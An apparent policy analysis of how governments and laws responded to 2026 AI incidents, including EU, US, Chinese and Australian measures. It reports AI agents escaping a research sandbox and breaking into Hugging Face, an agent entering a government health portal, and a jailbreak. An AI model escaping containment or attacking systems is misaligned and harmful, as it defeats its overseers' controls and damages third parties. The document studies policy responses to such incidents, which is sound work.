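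The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could fine their providers from August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them against attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

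The EU law is unusual in addressing bypasses directly, because the testing it requires includes trying to jailbreak the model. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

OpenAI signed the code. If the five days ran from 20 July, its report on Hugging Face would have been due on 25 July, ten days earlier than under a widened version of SB 53. But the AI Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. The EU therefore has a stronger claim to a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already for sale, than on the research model, which did most of the damage but was never for sale.

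Britain has more testing expertise than legal power. The AI Security Institute has jailbroken many models and published an account of agents misbehaving in a test, but it needs developers' cooperation to examine closed models before release. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but had published no such bill by the end of 2025.

China already requires companies to assess the security of many AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. In November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that work would speed up on AI legislation and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Standards covering development and release could affect both sandbox escapes and open-weight models. Their effect will depend on whether they are mandatory and how far they address misuse abroad.

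In December 2025, Australia decided to rely mainly on existing laws and a new safety institute. When an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal in June 2026, the public learned of it only 98 days later. The prime minister complained about the late notice, the same gap that appeared in the Hugging Face case. Such a complaint puts pressure on one company but doesn't require others to report sooner.

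### Can any of these rules reach foreign open-weight models?

The EU AI Act goes furthest. It applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can fine developers and ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. A Chinese company that wants European customers therefore has a reason to comply. But withdrawing a model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

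The FRONTIER Act is also broadly worded. It covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. If a developer sold access to a model and later published the weights, the release could count as a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment. When someone modifies an existing model, the Act also counts the computation used in the original training, so an American company that built on a Chinese model might be covered.

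The bill might not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3. The company could have been too small, or trained its model with too little computing power, to meet the thresholds. Even if it did meet them, American officials would have had trouble enforcing a penalty against a company with little business in the United States. The US government put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. This limits the company's access to American technology but doesn't prevent anyone from downloading its models.

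The executive order and the September accord do even less here, because both depend on voluntary cooperation from developers. CAISI can test foreign open-weight models without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2 in July, but only once the weights are public. Defenders can learn from the results what attackers now have, but the tests come too late to delay the release.

China's government could do the most to limit Chinese releases. Its current rules for generative AI focus on services offered to the public inside China, so they largely don't cover foreigners who download the weights. An agreement between China and the United States could in principle cover such releases, but no measure now in force reliably prevents someone abroad from publishing a dangerous model. Rules on closed models can therefore protect against hacking for, at best, the few months before an open-weight model catches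 up.

### What the incidents actually changed

If jailbreaks and escapes persuaded governments to act sooner, the evidence should be in measures that began after them. Many of the most important ones began earlier:

| Measure | Under way before the 2026 incidents? | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | In force | Bypasses, serious incidents, open-weight release |
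| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force | Catastrophic risk, a few escapes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Starts January 2027 | Serious incidents |
| CAISI's testing | Yes | Voluntary | Bypasses, dangerous capabilities |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | In force, voluntary for companies | Defence |
| H.R. 9925 | Yes, as part of a larger draft | Not passed | Escapes, internal use, open-weight release |
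| State investigations | No | Continuing | The Hugging Face breach and other incidents |
| FTC investigation | Probably not | Continuing | Safety incidents and safeguards |
| September accord | Probably not | Voluntary | Monitoring, controls and audits |

H.R. 9925 came from legislation drafted before the attack on Hugging Face, though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took it from the larger Great American AI Act. A draft of that act was already circulating on 9 July, when the Congressional Research Service mentioned it, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The breach may still win the bill more votes.

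The September accord is more likely a response. It came within a week of the news about the Australian portal, and the new task force soon told companies to report incidents. Timing alone can't prove this, since officials had been negotiating with the same companies for months.

The state investigations are the clearest case of the escapes prompting government action, because the attorneys general named the breach as their reason. The escapes led to subpoenas and probably a set of promises, while the Fable 5 jailbreak led to an order that lasted 18 days. As of December, neither had led to a binding, lasting rule in the United States. This is only weak evidence that the argument for governing sooner lacks political force, because legislatures rarely pass a complicated law within five months.

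Sandbox escapes may prompt officials to act more readily than jailbreaks do. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim, a date and a company that admitted responsibility, all of which a jailbreak usually lacks until somebody uses it to cause harm. The capability of new models seems to matter more to governments than either kind of incident, since it prompted the June executive order before any of the year's major incidents was public.

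### Rules for closed doors, or the laws already in place?

Most proposals to regulate AI deal with what companies release. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) makes a similar case and calls for policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research, so that companies can't run dangerous experiments however they like.

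MacCarthy and Beier start from the premise that companies can't guarantee that a model under test will behave as intended or that a sandbox will hold it. The safest response would be to delay the riskiest experiments until better controls exist, but a single company has little reason to wait, because a competitor might pull ahead. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the participants' individual choices leave everyone worse off. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful.

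This argument doesn't depend on forecasts of human extinction, and MacCarthy and Beier call the media's attention to those forecasts distracting. They overstate one point when they write that the models involved had not been released, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product. This hardly affects their case, because the version under test had reduced safeguards and its developer put it in an environment that failed. A rule on public releases would not have covered either decision.

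A national rule would still not cover tests by a competing company working abroad. MacCarthy and Beier's own account of the race also explains why companies would resist binding protocols, since some believe that a less responsible developer will build the same systems anyway.

In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a narrower proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Disclosure would not stop a badly designed test, but it would show officials which companies give their agents the most freedom. SB 53 already requires summaries of internal risks, but this proposal is broader because it would cover how much of the development work AI systems do.

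After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that existing cybersecurity laws are probably sufficient for AI, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). He has no obvious reason to excuse the harm to his own company, but its business depends on people freely publishing models, so he does have reason to oppose broad new rules.

Existing law works well when a person directs the attack. Robbing a company is still illegal when a criminal uses a jailbroken model to do it, and the June executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize such cases. An AI policy specialist told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law.

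Hacking law is difficult to apply here because no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted the attack. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that the law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Prosecutors could argue that a company knew its agents were likely to attack someone, but that is much harder to prove than an ordinary hacker's intent, especially when the company had built a sandbox to prevent such attacks.

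A victim could instead sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. The court would ask whether the company took reasonable care, and the missed alert of 27 June would be important evidence. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI worked it out and told them. So even people who want to rely on existing law have a good reason to support a duty to notify victims.

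Bailey, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, wants the United States to produce more capable open-weight models that defenders can control, because safeguards blocked Hugging Face from analysing the attack with American models. Such models would help defenders, but attackers could use them too. He does not think openness is enough by itself, and also calls for shared standards on how companies and governments identify and disclose incidents.

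Legal scholars were still working through these questions in November, when Harvard Law School held a forum on how government should respond to the Hugging Face attack (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). Governments could combine both approaches. Existing law can punish people who misuse AI, and new rules could require careful testing and early warnings for cases where nobody intended harm.
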